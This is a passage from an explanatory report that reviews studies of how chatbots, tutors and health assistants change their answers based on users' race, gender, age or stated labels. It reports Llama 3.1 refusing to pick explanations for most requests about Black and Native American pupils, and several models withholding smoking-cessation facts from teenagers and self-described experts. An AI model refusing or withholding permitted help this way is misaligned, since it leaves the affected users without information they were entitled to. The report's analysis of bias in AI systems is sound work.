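The chatbot's appearance also affected how much personalisation people wanted. Respondents who saw a chatbot called Kate, with a White woman's face, wanted it to personalise 43.5% of answers, compared with 40.6% for those who saw one called Imani, with a Black woman's face. Both Black and White respondents wanted more attention to race when the chatbot's face did not match their own race. Wang and colleagues suggest that people may take the face as a sign of who the product was built for, and ask for a correction if it seems built for others.

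The chatbots' behaviour fits the argument less well. Everyone in the field study had switched personalisation on, yet ChatGPT still offered nearly all its users Italian and Mexican food. A Black user who turned personalisation on in spring 2025 seems to have faced little risk of stereotyped recommendations, but also to have gained little relevance. Both fears may be reasonable, but there is little evidence that users must trade one against the other. The study also did not measure whether the generic lists suited White users better, which would have to be true for the lists to be indirectly discriminatory.

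Users may have a third option, which is to describe their tastes instead of their group. If someone tells an assistant that she loves Ethiopian food, it does not need to guess her tastes from her race. This takes effort, especially for people whose tastes are far from the default. Wang and colleagues also found that many people write instructions too vague to act on. The remaining problem seems to me more an unfair burden than a true double bind.

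### One group, several cues

Two studies from January 2026 help explain why simulated and real users get such different treatment. In one, Tonneau and colleagues sent 14.8 million prompts about health, salaries and law to Llama 3.1, OLMo 2 and OpenAI's GPT-5.2. They used cues to the user's race, such as a name or an old conversation, and compared how each cue shifted the answers across all the questions. Different cues for the same race produced only moderately similar patterns of shifts, with an average correlation of 0.66, where 1 would be a perfect match. The same kind of cue for Black and White users produced almost the same pattern (0.98). The kind of cue therefore mattered more than the race it indicated.

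The choice of cue could reverse the apparent bias. In eight of the nine combinations of model and subject, Black users got more favourable answers with at least one cue and less favourable answers with another, and the two results were too far apart to put down to chance. The same was true for gender in eight of the nine combinations. An auditor who used a single cue would have disagreed with the majority of cues about the direction of the gap in 32.4% of cases for race and 22.6% for gender. But the majority is not necessarily right, since the result for dialect, which many people really use, differed from it in six of the nine combinations.

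Tonneau and colleagues also asked the models to name the user's race. Llama and GPT-5.2 identified Black users 99% of the time from an explicit statement, but only 14.5% and 9.7% of the time from dialect, and less than 2% from a past conversation. OLMo never inferred from dialect that a user was Black, but its advice showed the largest dialect gaps of the three models, between 4% and 8% depending on the subject and not always in the same direction. The grammar alone seems to have changed OLMo's answers, so preventing it from guessing race would not have closed the gaps.

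In *One Persona, Many Cues, Different Results*, Weeber, Neplenbroek and colleagues (2026) put 1,666 questions to seven models with six kinds of cue. They made 24 comparisons per cue, each covering one question set and either age, gender or race. The three cues below show the range.

| Cue | Comparisons with a significant group difference |
|---|---|
| Identity stated in the user's message | 20 of 24 |
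| Real person's chat history | 9 of 24 |
| Name in the system prompt | 1 of 24 |

Weeber and colleagues think a stated identity has such a strong effect because it signals that the user wants the answer to reflect it. For example, older users got salary recommendations up to $5,000 higher, but only when the prompt stated their age. Assuming that the real gaps are smaller is not enough to correct for this. Chat histories produced a difference in nine cases, and another cue produced the same differences between the same groups in only two of them.

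Of these cues, chat histories are the closest to ordinary use. In *Topics as Proxies for Sociodemographics*, Neplenbroek, Sarti and colleagues (2026) added questions about salaries, benefits, medicine, law and politics to more than 34,000 conversations from people who had reported their own traits. The models included Qwen3.6, released in 2026. Where groups differed significantly, the largest gap in recommended salary was $571. On the yes-or-no questions, the groups furthest apart got different answers to at most two or three out of 50. Individual conversations had a much larger effect, changing recommended salaries by up to $20,000.

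The researchers also had Kimi K2.6, a much larger Chinese model, guess seven traits from a single conversation. Its guesses were more accurate than always naming the most common group for only two traits, gender and English proficiency. The chats in the 2025 experiment with the probe consisted almost entirely of stereotyped items, while real conversations contain few, which may explain why the two results seem to conflict.

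The topics people had discussed predicted the models' advice better than their demographic traits did. The models recommended higher salaries to people who had discussed luxury travel and lower salaries to people who had discussed looking for a job. They were also more likely to tell people who had discussed pets to see a doctor, for which the researchers have no intuitive explanation. But topics differ between groups. Younger people talk more about job searches, which helps explain why they got slightly lower salary figures. Accounting for topic reduced the apparent influence of demographic traits by only about 14%.

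If a model gives a user a lower salary figure because they asked about job applications last week, this is closer to indirect discrimination, because younger users end up slightly worse off. It is not stereotyping, because the model has not treated the user as a member of any group. The lower figure is also bad advice for a user of any age.

### When the system has a label

Some services hold explicit labels because the user has stated a trait or the operator has supplied a profile. In *Alignment by Stereotyping* (September 2026), Zhong, Li and colleagues tested what models do with these labels. They took 1,000 people from the World Values Survey, an international poll on subjects such as religion, politics and trust, and had seven models predict each person's answers to 55 questions. The models had either no information, a profile listing traits such as age, education and occupation, or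 a conversation.

Profiles made the predictions more accurate for five of the seven models. For GPT-5.1, the average correlation with people's real answers rose from 0.58 to 0.61. But the predictions also moved towards the middle of each group. Suppose the typical answer in Maria's age group to a ten-point question about religion is 7, and her own answer is 3. If the model predicts 6 for her, it has placed her closer to the group than she is. Zhong and colleagues calculated how often this happened across a person's whole set of answers. With a profile, it happened 80.8% of the time for GPT-5.1, compared with about 50% when they substituted the answers of another random member of the group.

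This is partly good forecasting. Someone who knows only a stranger's age, education and occupation will make smaller errors by guessing near the group's typical answer. The result therefore reflects how little a profile contains at least as much as a fault in the model. Forecasting becomes stereotyping when a service treats the forecast as the user's own opinion, for instance by using it to choose which arguments to show her.

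Conversations made the predictions less typical of the group, and the rate for GPT-5.1 fell to 32.4%. Zhong and colleagues see this as a partial remedy. However, the correlation with people's real answers also fell, to between 0.54 and 0.57, which is lower than with no information, so GPT-5.1's predictions had not become more like the person. Most of these conversations were artificial ones about careers or investments, which may reveal little about someone's religion or politics. In a check on 80 real conversations, the predictions of three of four models also became less typical of the group.

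A voice suggests the speaker's age and gender, so voice assistants receive demographic cues with every question. *Personalization Without Stereotyping* (Ambilduke, Brun and colleagues, 2026) tested eight speech models with synthetic voices. In one test, the speaker's traits were irrelevant, and the model chose between a continuation that fitted a stereotype and one that went against it. In another, the user asked for a personalised answer, and the model chose, for example, between a men's and a women's razor.

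The models appeared fairer when they had only the voice because they often recognised a trait without connecting it with the stereotype. MOSS-Audio correctly identified 96% of elderly speakers, and Qwen3-Omni 88%. From the voice alone, they chose the stereotyped continuation 60% and 53% of the time, where 50% would mean no bias. When a written label also stated that the speaker was elderly, those figures rose to 79% and 85%.

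Requested personalisation worked badly for the same reason. On health questions whose answer depends on sex, the models chose correctly for 83% of female voices but only 32% of male ones. They favoured the female answer almost as strongly when they had only a transcript, so they were mostly defaulting to it. A written label largely fixed this but also increased stereotyping in the other test. Ambilduke and colleagues trace most of the stereotyping to the text model inside each system, because transcripts produced much the same pattern as speech.

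Labels can also come from someone who wants to persuade the user. For *Who Gets Which Message?*, Islam (2026) had GPT-4o, Llama 3.3 and Mistral Large write 1,320 short messages in favour of either fossil fuels or clean energy. Each prompt named a gender, an age group, an American region and a theme such as patriotism. All three models wrote with more certainty for men, using words like "will" and "must" more often relative to words like "might" and "could". On a scale from −1 (pure hedging) to 1 (pure certainty), GPT-4o averaged −0.06 for men and −0.19 for women. Messages for women contained more words such as "warm" and "beloved", and those for people over 65 more often stressed kindness and care.

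Islam combines certainty, forceful verbs and commands into an index of persuasive wording. Messages aimed at men scored significantly higher with GPT-4o and Llama but not with Mistral, which used more commands in messages aimed at women. The index relies on crude word counts. In the published examples, "Shall we?" counts as certainty, and the noun "storms" in "We've seen storms worsen" counts as a forceful verb. Islam also concludes that adding a region and theme strengthens the stereotypes, but the comparison set without them had only 16 messages per model, too few to test certainty at all. The audit shows that models change their tone along stereotyped lines when an operator names the audience. It did not measure whether readers found the messages more convincing.

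### What the 2025 field study leaves unknown

The participants in Wang and colleagues' field study used GPT-4o mini, a small model even then, and the Gemini of spring 2025. Most of the information ChatGPT had about them came from a short list of saved memories, which most of them did not know existed. Assistants now build up profiles in the background and can read email, calendars and bank accounts. The small differences found in 2025 may therefore reflect how little information the systems had, and are weak evidence about an assistant that has years of someone's chats.

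Tests of newer models fill only part of this gap. GPT-5.2 answered with a single word or number, outside the ChatGPT app, and Qwen3.6 and Kimi K2.6 were given only one conversation at a time. The few signs of change are mixed. Without any cues, Llama 3.1 and OLMo 2 classified nearly every user as White, whereas GPT-5.2 usually answered "Unknown". But GPT-5.2 correctly identified Black users from their names in up to 36% of prompts, compared with at most 11% for Llama. A long conversation history could make such guesses more accurate, or it could provide enough information about the user that the model doesn't need to guess.

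## What goes wrong when teaching material and feedback are personalised?

Schools hold information about pupils that most chatbots would have to guess. A learning platform may store a pupil's grades, first language and disability status, and teachers have good reasons to mention some of these when they ask an AI tool for help. Explicitly stated labels produced the strongest stereotyping in laboratory tests of chatbots, and AI tools used in education may receive such labels. The most detailed evidence about the effects of these labels in education concerns comments on pupils' essays.

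### One essay, thirteen prompts

*Marked Pedagogies* (Tan, Phalen and Demszky, 2026) used 600 persuasive essays by American eighth-graders (about 13 years old). Half were letters to a principal about compulsory community service, and half argued that a face-like hill on Mars is natural. The researchers asked four models (GPT-4o, GPT-3.5 and two Llama models) to act as an English teacher and write comments to help the pupil revise. They then repeated the request 12 times for each essay, each time adding a different description of the pupil, such as "The student is White" or "The student has a learning disability designation." Because the essay stayed the same, nothing in the pupil's work could justify different comments.

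Any two sets of comments will differ somewhat by chance. To find the words that a label reliably made more common, Tan and colleagues compared each word's odds in two sets of comments. A word's odds are its count divided by the count of all other words. The logarithm of the ratio between the two odds is zero when the word is equally common in both sets. Rare words can produce extreme ratios by chance, so the method first adds the same background text, called a prior, to both sets. It then divides the logarithm by its standard error to get a z-score. If only chance is at work, a z-score is above 1.96 or below -1.96 about 5% of the time.

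Suppose the comments for Black and White pupils contain 100,000 words each, and "powerful" appears 90 times in the first set and 30 times in the second. These counts are invented. The simplest prior adds the combined total, 120 uses in 200,000 words, to each set. The counts become 210 and 150 in 300,000 words, which gives:

- log-odds ratio = ln(210 / 299,790) − ln(150 / 299,850) ≈ 0.337
- standard error ≈ √(1/210 + 1/150) ≈ 0.107
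- z ≈ 0.337 / 0.107 ≈ 3.1

"Powerful" therefore passes the test. A word that appeared three times in one set and once in the other would have the same threefold ratio, but a z-score of only about 0.6. Tan and colleagues also required at least 30 occurrences, removed words about the essay topics, and kept only words that passed for more than one model. The table gives some of the 20 strongest words for seven of the labels.

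| Label (compared with) | More common in the comments | Less common |
|---|---|---|
| Black (White) | powerful, our, experience, systemic | evidence, claim, unclear, grammar |
| Hispanic (White) | cultural, family, English, vocabulary | evidence, argument, counterargument, reasoning |
| Female (male) | love, empathy, feel, wonderful | claim, data, example, explain |
| English learner (no label) | spelling, verb, apostrophe, correct | evidence, argument, counterargument, reasoning |
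| Learning disability (no label) | let's, great, simpler, shorter | argument, analysis, reasoning, vague |
| Low achievement (high) | spelling, error, unclear, avoid | strengthen, compelling, nuanced, depth |
| Unmotivated (motivated) | let's, great, love, interesting | clarity, structure, nuanced, strengthen |

Tan and colleagues report both positive feedback bias (too much praise) and feedback withholding bias (too little substantive criticism) for pupils whom the prompt described as Black, Hispanic, Asian, female, unmotivated or learning-disabled. The models corrected English learners' grammar and spelling instead of commenting much on their arguments. They did this to some extent with Hispanic pupils too, although the prompt gave no information about their English. Some comments were odd, such as GPT-3.5's suggestion that a girl write about how service benefits "girls like us" and GPT-4o's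 advice to an Asian pupil to capitalise "I" to show self-respect.

To measure the shift, the researchers calculated the share of each comment made up of a label's 20 words, leaving out common words and words about the topic. The English-learner label raised this share from about 4.9% to 8.7%, and the label "Black" raised it from 1.0% to 2.9%. Some increase was guaranteed because the researchers had chosen words that were more common in those same comments. The race results also depended more on the essay topic. Only 24–38% of the top words for race and gender appeared for both topics, compared with 63–72% for learning needs and motivation, though many of the unmatched words were near-synonyms.

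Word counts also don't show how many weaknesses a comment identified or whether it was right about them. For example, Tan and colleagues conclude that the models assumed Black pupils had weak English, but "spelling", "correct" and "grammar" were less common in the comments written for those pupils. The table supports the claim about withheld criticism much better.

The effects were weaker when the prompt gave only a name, such as Lakisha, Juan or Emily. Comments for Black names still contained more words from the "Black" list, but the differences were less consistent. This matters for judging the risk because a teacher is more likely to type in a name or an English-learner designation than a pupil's race. The labels for motivation, language and disability also changed the comments more, in absolute terms, than the racial labels did.

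### Choosing how hard an explanation should be

Comments on an essay can at least draw on the pupil's work, but a tutor may have to choose the difficulty of an explanation before the pupil has done any. In *LLMs are Biased Teachers*, Weissburg, Anand and colleagues (2024) gave language models explanations of the same subject at three or five levels and asked which suited a pupil described by a single trait, such as "low-income" or "female". They also had models write their own explanations, and used readability formulas to estimate the school grade of each text.

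The difficulty of the material varied with pupils' traits in every category tested, but not always in the direction a stereotype would predict. GPT-4o picked easier news articles for female pupils than for male ones, but harder articles for physically disabled pupils than for able-bodied ones. When the three main models wrote their own texts, the differences by disability and income did follow stereotypes. GPT-4o explained exchange rates to a low-income pupil using the example of swapping apples for oranges, and to a high-income pupil using international business and investment. Errors in either direction can hurt pupils, who learn little from material that is far too easy or far too hard.

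Weissburg and colleagues report the most bias for income and disability, and the least for race and gender. But their scores are a poor guide to the size of the bias, because the formula divides each gap by the spread of levels within the same category. If a category had only two groups, average levels of 2.0 and 2.1 would get the same scores as 1.0 and 3.0. The prompt also asked for the explanation that best fitted the pupil's "experience and prior knowledge" while giving only a demographic trait, so the model had little basis for choosing except a generalisation. Llama 3.1 sometimes refused to choose, and did so for over 90% of the requests about Black and Native American pupils but under 20% of the others. A real tutor that refused this often would leave those pupils without an explanation.

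### Pronouns, names and whole conversations

Models may also react to gender in what a pupil writes. In *Benchmarking Educational LLMs with Analytics*, Du, Borchers and Cukurova (2026) swapped gendered words in 600 school essays, turning "he" into "she" and "cowboys" into "cowgirls", and compared the feedback from six models. They converted each piece of feedback into an embedding, a list of numbers that is close to the lists for texts with similar meanings. They then measured the distance between the embeddings of the feedback on the original and altered essays.

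Changing male words in an essay to female ones shifted the feedback from all six models by more than chance, with small to medium effects, but the reverse change had no clear effect on any of them. Some shift is harmless, because an essay about cowgirls should get comments about cowgirls. But that would presumably happen in both directions, and the study doesn't establish why only one had a clear effect. The swap also changes the gender of the people in the essay, not that of its author.

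In a second test, the prompt introduced the writer as John from a boys' school, Emily from a girls' school or Alex from a mixed school. GPT-5 mini, GPT-4o mini and Llama 3 responded differently to the three, while Gemini 2.5 Pro and two DeepSeek models did not. Du and colleagues found that GPT-4o mini gave boys more optional suggestions ("You could have used…") and girls more instructions ("Avoid overly complex sentences"), but the difference was slight. On their count of phrases that leave the choice to the pupil, feedback to boys scored 28.0, to girls 27.1 and to Alex 25.5, so the girls' score was closer to the boys' than to the neutral case.

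*EduFair-Bench* (Zhao, Radmehr and colleagues, 2026) found that a name had larger effects in some of the tutoring conversations it generated with five models. Each tutor worked through maths, physics and chemistry questions with a pupil played by another language model. A third model then judged whether the tutor had spotted mistakes, broken the problem into steps, withheld the answer, suggested a usable next step and kept a suitable tone. Human annotators checked a sample of these judgements and mostly agreed.

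The researchers compared groups question by question, using a measure that is 0 when the differences balance out and 1 when they all favour the same group. They treat 0.10 as large enough to matter. Stating that a pupil was an immigrant or had a first language other than English usually made more difference than stating gender or family income. The largest value was 0.28, for first language with a DeepSeek tutor in physics. With names alone, the average was 0.14 in physics and about 0.07 in the other two subjects. Stated traits barely affected Llama 3.1, but its value reached 0.21 when the names differed in both gender and ethnicity. Names affected GPT-5-mini, the most advanced tutor in the test, less than stated traits did.

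Zhao and colleagues' headline figures leave out the direction of each gap, so they don't show whether immigrants got better or worse tutoring. Averaging gaps without their direction would also give a positive number even if the gaps were pure noise, so part of the name effect may be noise. The study does show that training a model to teach better doesn't necessarily make it fairer. One of the models was a version of another with this extra training. In physics, the training cut the gap in tone from 0.29 to 0.16 but raised the gap in spotting mistakes from 0.15 to 0.21.

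### The tools that schools use

Schools rarely use a bare model. Tan and colleagues name Brisk, MagicSchool and Khanmigo among the products that American districts are piloting, and a company can add its own system prompt and filters to the underlying model. Tests of a bare model may therefore overstate or understate the problems that occur in classrooms.

*Autoscoring Anticlimax* (2026), a paper mainly about automated marking, also tests Khanmigo, Khan Academy's assistant. In July 2024, the researchers used its tool for writing individualized education programs, which are legally binding plans for American pupils with disabilities. They described a third-grader who was struggling in maths and good at sports, and changed only the pupil's race. Among the 69 distinct plans, 81% of those for White pupils included small-group or one-to-one teaching by the teacher, compared with 43% for Hispanic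 pupils and 28% for Black pupils. Timers to keep the pupil on task appeared in 48% of the plans for Black pupils and 10% of those for White pupils.

These are large differences in the help a child would receive. But the researchers typed the child's race into the disability box, which few teachers would do. This may have led the model to treat race as the child's problem. They got different plans for the same child only by adding spaces to the text, so the 69 plans are more like variations on three answers than evidence about 69 children. The test shows that Khanmigo's safeguards in 2024 could fail on a careless entry, but not how often they failed in normal use.

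Common Sense Media, a non-profit that reviews technology for children, ran a more realistic test using only names. According to Chalkbeat's *AI teacher tools display racial bias when generating student behavior plans* (2025), the non-profit's staff asked MagicSchool and Google's Gemini for behaviour plans for an aggressive pupil who struggled with reading, using typically White names 50 times and typically Black names 50 times. Gemini recommended calm responses and consistent positive reinforcement for Annie, but "immediate" responses to aggression for Lakeesha. Chalkbeat quotes such examples without giving rates, and both companies said they could not reproduce the findings. Google still switched off the shortcut to its behaviour plan feature for further testing. MagicSchool said it tells teachers not to enter names.

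Teachers would have trouble noticing such a pattern, because each plan looks reasonable alone and the difference appears only across many plans. Versions of the same product may also behave differently. Digital Promise's *How We Respond to the Unique Challenges of AI in EdTech Development* (2025) describes an audit of LiveHint AI, a tutor that pupils already use. Simulated pupils stated an identity, wrote in Indian English or made typing errors, and the tutor's reactions varied with its underlying model. A school's tutor could therefore become biased in a different way after an update that nobody there had noticed.

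Some results are more reassuring. *Nonstandard English and the Automated Scoring* reports that small changes in the number of dialect features did not affect how GPT marked pupils' maths answers. In *Educators' Perceptions of Large Language Models as Tutors* (2025), a blind comparison of written maths tutoring, people with teaching experience rated AI tutors above human ones for engagement, empathy, conciseness and guiding pupils step by step. Some of the benefits to teachers also come from personalisation. According to a review in *GenAITEd Ghana* (2026), teachers who used MagicSchool said it sped up planning and helped them adapt lessons for different pupils, though they had to check its output.

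### Could gentler feedback hold pupils back?

Criticism of an argument gives a pupil something specific to fix. Suppose two pupils hand in the same letter opposing community service, and it doesn't answer the obvious objection that volunteers help people in need. One is told that the letter needs a counterargument, adds a paragraph and learns to look for objections next time. The other is told that the personal story is powerful, corrects two spellings and hands in a letter with the same gap. The loss on one assignment is small, but it could add up over several years of school. Praise might also suggest that the work is already good enough. Tan and colleagues cite research in which learners became discouraged when feedback implied that they could not improve.

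Less criticism is not always harmful, though. Mei Tan told The Hechinger Report, an education news site, that even the comments written without a label were rather discouraging and focused on corrections. A pupil who gets fewer such comments may be more willing to revise. The encouragement to use personal experience, which the models gave Black pupils more often, may be good advice for a letter to a principal. Many educators also argue that acknowledging pupils' backgrounds keeps them engaged. The most worrying comments offer encouragement instead of help with the argument, because a good teacher can give both.

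None of the audits described here measured what pupils learned. No pupils read the comments in *Marked Pedagogies*, Zhao and colleagues used simulated pupils, and Weissburg and colleagues leave long-term effects to future research. The same gap exists for tailoring that is meant to help. *PATS* (2026), which describes a tutor that adapts its strategy to a pupil's personality, also used simulated pupils and calls for work with schools on learning outcomes.

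Researchers studying real learners have mostly tested whether AI help works at all. Tan and colleagues cite early studies in which feedback from language models increased revision and motivation. *Incentivizing supplemental math assignments and using AI-generated hints* (2024), from the University of California, Los Angeles, links AI-generated hints to better exam results, though this may be because keener students used them more. To find out whether a label does harm, researchers would need to give some pupils feedback from a model that has the label and others feedback from a model that does not, then compare what the pupils later write without help.

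Human teachers have similar biases, and the terms for withheld criticism and excess praise come from research on teachers. Tan and colleagues review studies in which teachers, especially White teachers, overpraised minority pupils and avoided criticising them for fear of seeming racist. Teachers also expected less of English learners and of pupils with a disability label. Weissburg and colleagues cite research in which teachers' mistaken beliefs about pupils' abilities damaged those pupils' results, so a model's inaccurate estimates of ability could plausibly harm pupils too.

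Tan told The Hechinger Report that the models "are picking up on the biases that humans exhibit". This is likely, since they learn from human writing, but her study did not trace any pattern to its source. It also did not ask teachers to comment on the same 600 essays, so it cannot show whether pupils would get fairer feedback from a person. A model is easier to audit, because a teacher asked to mark one essay 13 times would notice the repetition, but a single model can repeat its bias in every school that uses it.

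### Adapting to the work or to the label

A teacher could defend the models' responses, because good teaching adapts to a pupil's English and disabilities, and a tutor that ignored both would fail many children. Tan and colleagues write that adapting to a pupil's traits may be better than pedagogical "blindness", provided that the approach is explicit and someone is accountable for it. Common Sense Media's *AI Teacher Assistants* similarly recommends telling these tools about pupils' learning needs, but advises against using them to write special-education or behaviour plans, which draw on many sources over a long period.

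The objection is strongest when the label adds something that the essay cannot show. An English-learner designation is a reason to explain "counterargument" in plainer language, but not to leave the counterargument out. It does not justify extra grammar corrections either, because the essay already shows the pupil's mistakes. In the *Marked Pedagogies* experiment, adding the label increased the number of comments about grammar even though the grammar was identical.

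"Learning disability" is harder to use well, because it covers many conditions. Shorter sentences might help one pupil and hold back another who reads slowly but argues well. The pupil's own support plan is a much better guide than the category. The label "low achievement" summarises real performance, but that performance is in the past, and a pupil who has just written a strong essay needs comments on that essay. Race and gender give a tutor no information about whether a paragraph lacks evidence.

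A tutor can also misjudge a pupil by relying too much on past performance. If a pupil struggled with fractions in October and the tutor still sets easy ones in March, it is treating an old result as a lasting trait. Weissburg and colleagues suggest that tutors may correct early misjudgements as they learn more about a pupil, but did not test this. Correction also depends on which questions the tutor sets, because a pupil who only gets easy ones cannot show that they could manage harder ones. A tutor can avoid this by occasionally setting a harder task and adjusting to the pupil's answer.

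## What goes wrong when health messages are personalised?

Health services were using computers to tailor advice long before chatbots existed. A leaflet that recommends brisk walks is little use to someone whose lung disease leaves them breathless on the stairs. Tailored programmes therefore ask about a person's condition, habits and obstacles, and an algorithm picks messages to match. In trials, this usually helps a little. A language model can tailor advice much more finely because it writes each answer afresh, but this also means nobody has checked which facts it will leave out for which user.

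### How much does tailoring help?

Hao, Goetze and colleagues (2023), in *Effectiveness of Computer-Tailored Health Communication in Increasing Physical Activity*, pooled 18 randomised trials of people with, or at risk of, long-term conditions such as diabetes and heart disease. Tailored messages raised physical activity by 0.16 standard deviations compared with general health information, and by 0.29 compared with no information. If daily step counts had a standard deviation of 3,000 (an invented figure), these would be gains of about 480 and 870 steps a day. Such gains are worth having if the messages are cheap. But half of the studies in the wider review had a moderate to high risk of bias, and Hao and colleagues found no strong evidence that any one way of tailoring worked better than another.

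Some of the benefit of personalised health messages comes from receiving any message at all. *A systematic review of three approaches for constructing physical activity messages* reports that tailored messages did significantly better than no message, or a message on another subject, in six out of six studies. They did significantly better than a generic message about exercise in only one out of six, though three more showed a trend in their favour.

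Extra contact with researchers can also be mistaken for an effect of tailoring. ISSUP's *Print-based self-help interventions for smoking cessation* summarises a review by Cochrane, an organisation that assesses medical evidence, which concluded that tailored guides to quitting smoking work slightly better than standard ones. However, people who get tailored guides often have more contact with the research team, and when Cochrane compared guides that came with equal contact, it found no difference in quit rates. *Efficacy of digital Interventions for smoking cessation by technology type* (2026), an analysis of 152 trials, found that people given personalised digital support were 1.86 times as likely to quit as people given standard care. This comparison also doesn't isolate the effect of personalisation, because it tests the whole digital programme.

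*A systematic review on personalization of treatment components in IBIs* (Schaeuffele, Zagorscak and colleagues, 2025) found 13 studies that compared personalised parts of online mental health treatment with standardised ones. Only one, which personalised several parts at once, reported significantly better mental health.

The gains look more useful for a single, simple action. *Addressing Cancer Screening Disparities in Little Haiti, Miami, USA* cites a meta-analysis of 88 studies in which 56% of women who got tailored messages had regular mammograms, against 50% in the comparison groups. That meta-analysis, *A meta-analysis of computer-tailored interventions for health behavior change* (Krebs, Prochaska and Rossi, 2010), also found that effects shrank once a programme ended, but held up better when the programme kept reassessing people than when it assessed them only once. This counts in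 favour of AI assistants, which can reassess a user in every conversation. But nearly all of this evidence comes from older systems, so it doesn't show how well a chatbot would do.

### Twelve smokers ask the same questions

Yousefi, Aiersilan and colleagues (2026), in *Same Question, Different Answers*, tested whether chatbots give everyone the same advice about quitting smoking, for which official guidance provides a standard. They wrote twelve personas by combining four ages (16, 21, 40 and 68) with three levels of self-described knowledge. One was a 40-year-old office manager with no medical background who had smoked a pack a day for 15 years. Another was a lung specialist of the same age who smoked in secret.

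Each persona asked how to quit, how to quit with gummies, how to quit with a necklace, and how to quit while pregnant. Gummies and necklaces are not approved methods, and the 68-year-old personas also asked about pregnancy. The researchers gave every combination of persona and question to six models, five times with no other instructions and five times with a system prompt meant to even out the answers, for a total of 2,880 responses. Software searched each response for seven kinds of fact, such as nicotine replacement, prescription medicines, withdrawal symptoms and telephone quit lines.

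Without the system prompt, every model named the prescription medicines, varenicline and bupropion, least often to teenagers. The gap between teenagers and the age group that saw the names most often ranged from 32 to 67 percentage points.

| Model | Age 16 | Age 21 | Age 40 | Age 68 | Age 16, with system prompt |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 57% | 70% | 78% | 88% | 100% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 50% | 98% | 97% | 97% | 97% |
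| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 47% | 78% | 90% | 85% | 93% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 15% | 37% | 65% | 75% | 87% |
| GPT-5.5 | 22% | 83% | 88% | 88% | 83% |
| Grok 4.3 | 55% | 100% | 98% | 100% | 75% |

Part of this gap may be medically justified. US regulators have not approved these medicines for adolescents who want to quit, and the US Preventive Services Task Force, the expert panel behind the official guidance, does not recommend them at that age. But the panel found too little evidence to judge them, rather than evidence of harm. Yousefi and colleagues also cite a 2025 trial in which varenicline, added to counselling, helped people aged 16 to 25 stop vaping.

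A careful answer to a 16-year-old could name the prescription medicines and explain why doctors don't usually start with them at that age. Claude Sonnet instead told one teenager to talk to a trusted adult, a school nurse or a counsellor, and named no prescription medicine. The software only checked for the medicines' names and could not distinguish a recommendation from a warning, so the audit doesn't show how many of the answers to teenagers were clinically wrong. Age limits cannot explain why Gemini 2.5 Pro named the medicines to 21-year-olds half as often as to 68-year-olds. Smoking history might explain the difference, since one of the 21-year-olds had only picked up the habit at parties.

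In five of the six models, self-described experts got fewer of the seven facts than novices. This result is harder to defend on clinical grounds, because the guidance is the same for a pharmacist as for a postal worker. Claude Sonnet gave novices an average of 4.17 facts and experts 2.74, while GPT-5.5 gave experts slightly more than novices. The lung doctor who smoked in secret got one of the shortest answers in the study, which covered two of the seven facts and dwelt on the shame that health workers who smoke often feel.

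That answer may be reasonable, since a lung specialist knows what nicotine patches are and shame may be the obstacle. Yousefi and colleagues reply that someone can know a drug exists without ever having considered taking it. They also worry that services encourage people to share their background to get better answers, when here sharing it made the answers less informative. Experts did benefit in one way, because all six models referred them to a doctor or other authority less often than they referred novices. Each persona differed from the others in several ways, so the audit cannot show whether the claim of expertise, the job or the smoking history caused any of this.

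### What the factual floor changed

The system prompt set what Yousefi and colleagues call a factual floor, a fixed set of core medical facts that every user should receive whenever they are relevant. The model could still adapt its tone, vocabulary and examples. The prompt told it to name nicotine replacement products and both prescription medicines, and to mention withdrawal symptoms, behavioural support and health risks. The prompt also told it not to leave out drug names because a user seemed young. The exception was pregnancy, where the model was to recommend behavioural support and a visit to a health professional instead.

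With the prompt, the gap between age groups in how often each model named the medicines fell to 10 points or less. All six models also sent fewer people elsewhere instead of answering, with Gemini 2.5 Flash dropping from half of its answers to 5%. Most models gave more facts overall, with Claude Sonnet rising from 3.71 to 5.08 on the three questions that did not concern pregnancy. The researchers spot-checked the pregnancy answers and found none that recommended the medicines. Five models usually named them to warn against them, while Grok mostly left them out, which seems to explain its low figure in the table's last column.

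The floor worked less well for experts, whose disadvantage narrowed in only three of the five models that had shown it. Grok, which had originally given the most facts, dropped from 6.14 to 5.53. Some of that drop was intended, because Grok stopped suggesting that people simply quit without help. But it also mentioned health risks in 63% of answers instead of 83%, although the prompt explicitly asked for them. This was apparently because its answers were half as long as before. An operator who had tested the prompt only on Claude would have missed this problem.

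A more basic fault is that the prompt applied the same floor to all ages. It pushed models to name adult medicines to a 16-year-old without requiring them to explain how the advice differs at that age. Yousefi and colleagues accept this and argue that a floor should equalise facts only between users to whom the same guidance applies. Writing and updating a floor for each such group takes much more work than writing one paragraph for everybody, but the effort would still be modest for a service that answers millions of health questions.

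### Do people understand personalised summaries better?

Giving every reader the same facts does not help those who cannot follow them. In *RELAY*, Chan, Han and colleagues (2026) studied whether personalisation helps people without medical training understand research. Fifty Americans each read summaries of six Cochrane reviews. For the first three, they read the plain-language summary that the review's authors or editors had written. For the other three, they asked a chatbot running on GPT-5.2 at least three questions and then read a new summary based on that conversation.

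On a 12-point test, the readers averaged 9.03 with the expert summaries and 9.83 with the personalised ones. Chance alone is unlikely to explain the difference (95% confidence interval 0.21 to 1.39 points). Twenty-seven people did better with personalisation and 13 did worse, most of them by a single point.

It is less clear that personalisation caused the gain. Everyone read the expert summaries first, so practice with this kind of test could have helped them with the personalised ones, although Chan and colleagues found no steady improvement within either half. The personalised summaries were also shorter (an average of 285 words, against 398), and readers had already spent several minutes asking questions about the subject. A fairer test would give a second group the same conversation followed by a standard summary.

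Five people's scores fell by more than one point, and the chatbot had led some of them away from the findings. One asked about health programmes in nurseries, and the chatbot described what such programmes often include. The review had found that these programmes made little or no difference to children's diet or exercise, but this reader then chose the opposite answers. Readers could not be relied on to notice such problems. They rated the personalised summaries higher on all nine qualities they were asked about, including how faithful the summary seemed, but their ratings were unrelated to how much they had understood.

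Chan and colleagues measured the risk in a separate test, in which five models wrote summaries with and without information about the reader. GPT-5.2 scored each claim 1 if the evidence fully supported it, 0.5 if it partly did and 0 if it did not support it at all. For claims that restated the review, GPT-5.2's own summaries averaged 0.976 without personalisation, 0.952 with a list of the reader's traits and 0.923 with the same traits written as a first-person life story. For background that the model added itself, the averages were 0.642, 0.509 and 0.488. Scores for this added background fell much further, but the drop overstates how much the model invented. The scorer checked each added claim against only five excerpts from medical papers, so a true statement could score 0 if none of them covered it.

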